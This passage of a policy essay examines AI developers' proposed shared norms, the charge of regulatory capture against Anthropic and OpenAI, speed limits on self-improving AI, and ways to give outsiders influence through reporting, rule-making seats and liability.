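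| Possible norm | What developers would gain | What it would mean for others |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of security threats | Fewer thefts and break-ins | Mostly a gain, since thieves could use a stolen model against anyone |
| Tell each other about incidents | A chance to fix the same fault | A gain if fixes spread, but a loss if the companies keep the news among themselves |
| Slow the growth of capabilities | Time for safety work, lower training costs and less pressure from rivals | Less risk, but later benefits and perhaps higher prices |
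| Keep new developers out | Higher profits and easier enforcement | Less choice and more concentrated power, though possibly a safer race |
| Avoid hiring each other's staff | Lower pay and fewer leaks | Lower pay for researchers, and less pressure on careless companies |
| Publish less research | Competitors learn less | Fewer dangerous details in circulation, but less evidence for outside scientists to check |

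Developers could fully follow a norm of reporting incidents to one another and still leave the victims uninformed. If OpenAI had told only its rivals about the Medicare breach, they could have checked their own agents at once while the Australian government still knew nothing. Charny notes that when companies settle matters privately, the public loses information such as accident rates. Manufacturers benefit from that secrecy, so they have no reason to treat it as a drawback.

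The public and the developers may both want a slowdown but disagree about how much. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn the developers $20 billion between them and add a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing the world $5 trillion. Leaving aside any benefit to customers, the expected cost is $50 billion. If the developers would bear only a tenth of that, or $5 billion, they would all prefer the early release. More trust between them wouldn't prevent it, because they would already agree to release early.

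Norms that keep newcomers out are harder to judge. In the examples from Armstrong and colleagues' model, five teams ran a greater risk of disaster than two. That is a respectable safety argument for limiting the number of frontier developers, but companies that only wanted to protect their profits would make it too.

Developers will probably enforce a norm most reliably when breaking it hurts another developer. A company that loses an engineer to a rival complains at once. If a developer skips a test that protects only the public, its competitors lose nothing, and some may welcome an excuse to skip it too.

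### The charge of capture

Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, accepts that Amodei sincerely believes what he writes, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf (2026) objects to letting an AI company shape its own regulation, whatever its leaders intend. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone the sale. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which supports his prediction that it will revise its proposals.

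Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent without state backing. He thinks they would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, more than bank supervisors. They might also earn a fifth of what the engineers around them do, and Karpf expects many would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking. The comparison with Andersen is a little unfair to METR, which takes no payment from the companies, but the much larger salaries there could still tempt its staff.

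David Sacks, the former Trump administration official, is suspicious for different reasons. Berkowitz quotes his warning that if OpenAI and Anthropic didn't slow down voluntarily, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get the government to regulate in the industry's interest. Berkowitz adds that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

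OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed training without waiting for Congress, so by Sacks's own test they deserve some credit. But the test can't rule out capture, because a leading company might accept a delay of a few weeks in return for rules that hold back smaller competitors for years.

This suspicion applies more specifically to the companies' request for an antitrust exemption, which Hanley and Rao call a ruse. Much depends on how broad the exemption is. If companies could lawfully discuss when to train and release models, they would also be discussing when customers could expect better or cheaper models. An exemption for exchanging particular kinds of safety information, with a public record and an expiry date, would give them far less opportunity to discuss such timing.

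The statement that the Center for AI Safety organised in November raises a different objection. According to The Next Web, its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Someone could accept that Anthropic gains nothing improper from its proposals and still ask what entitles it to take such a risk for everyone. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so we can infer little from their shared criticism about who they think should decide instead.

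### The developers' answer

Amodei answers that the risk depends on how people build AI and how societies govern it, so a careful company can reduce the danger by taking part. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, for its mission. Anthropic admitted embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI can point to its own costly pauses. These are good reasons to doubt that the companies' concern about safety is mere pretense. But Amodei's larger claim, that AI is safer than it would have been without Anthropic, is very hard to test, because nobody can observe how the other companies would have behaved without it.

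His support for binding law is a better answer to the charge that the industry wants to govern itself. In November he proposed legislation built on five principles:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier

A company that supports a law can also benefit from how Congress writes it. Suppose audits and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10 per cent for one with sales of $500 million. Lawmakers can reduce this disparity by exempting small developers, and the new state laws put their main duties on large ones.

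Speed limits are harder to explain as capture. They would bind the fastest company first, and METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic has been speeding up a great deal. Karpf's claim that the proposals all benefit Anthropic therefore seems too strong for the November version, which appeared after he wrote. A limit could still help the leader if it made overtaking harder. Anthropic's position would be more convincing if it supported a specific limit that hurt it more than it hurt OpenAI or Google.

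### How far a shared danger goes

Developers can also reply that they share the public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but they may still disagree with the public about how much risk to accept.

Suppose that life today is worth 100 to everyone and a catastrophe is worth 0. Safe advanced AI would raise the value to 110 for an ordinary person and to 150 for a founder who owned part of it. The ordinary person would accept a chance of catastrophe of up to about 9 per cent (1 − 100/110), and the founder up to 33 per cent (1 − 100/150). A norm that suited every founder could therefore allow more than three times the risk that most people would accept. Members of the public would also differ among themselves, and someone with an incurable illness might want to go faster than any founder.

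The shared interest is much weaker for smaller harms. Developers would bear little of the harm if their models put large numbers of people out of work or helped criminals defraud pensioners. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme seems to have followed this pattern, reducing accidents but not toxic pollution.

A shared fear of disaster also does not determine who should hold power afterwards. If four companies could reliably restrain one another and keep newcomers out, they would jointly control the most capable AI in the world. They could prevent every catastrophe and still decide among themselves who may use that AI and on what terms. Amodei's November essay shows how much political judgement developers already exercise, though most people affected by their decisions had no part in making them. He thinks pausing development is undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian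 states must not build powerful AI first, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

### Letting outsiders in

Public reporting is probably the simplest way to give outsiders some influence. Customers, employees and voters can't respond to a broken promise they never hear about. But a report has to contain something they can judge. Charny discusses a Japanese scheme that let manufacturers put a safety label on products that met certain standards. Consumers were free to buy unlabelled goods, which should have made the label worth earning, but there was no evidence that they knew what the standards were. A badge showing that evaluators had examined an AI model would have the same weakness unless the public could see the tests. It would also do little for people who never chose the model, such as the victims of a hacker who used it.

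Developers could give outsiders seats on the body that sets their rules. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its votes equally between business, environmental and social groups, so companies can't pass a rule alone. This makes the rules more legitimate, but not necessarily more effective. *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Allen Blackman, Leonard Goff and Marisol Rivera Planter, 2018) found that certification had no clear effect on deforestation in Mexico. Outsiders on an AI body would also need access to the developers' evidence, and somebody other than the developers would have to choose those outsiders.

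Outsiders would have more power if they could claim compensation. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. In the earlier example, if the developers bore half the expected cost instead of a tenth, the early release would cost them $25 billion and earn them $20 billion, so they would wait.

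Liability works best for harms a company can afford to pay for, while developers' fear for their own lives matters most for catastrophes that could kill everyone. Neither protects enough against a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible but leave its leaders unharmed.
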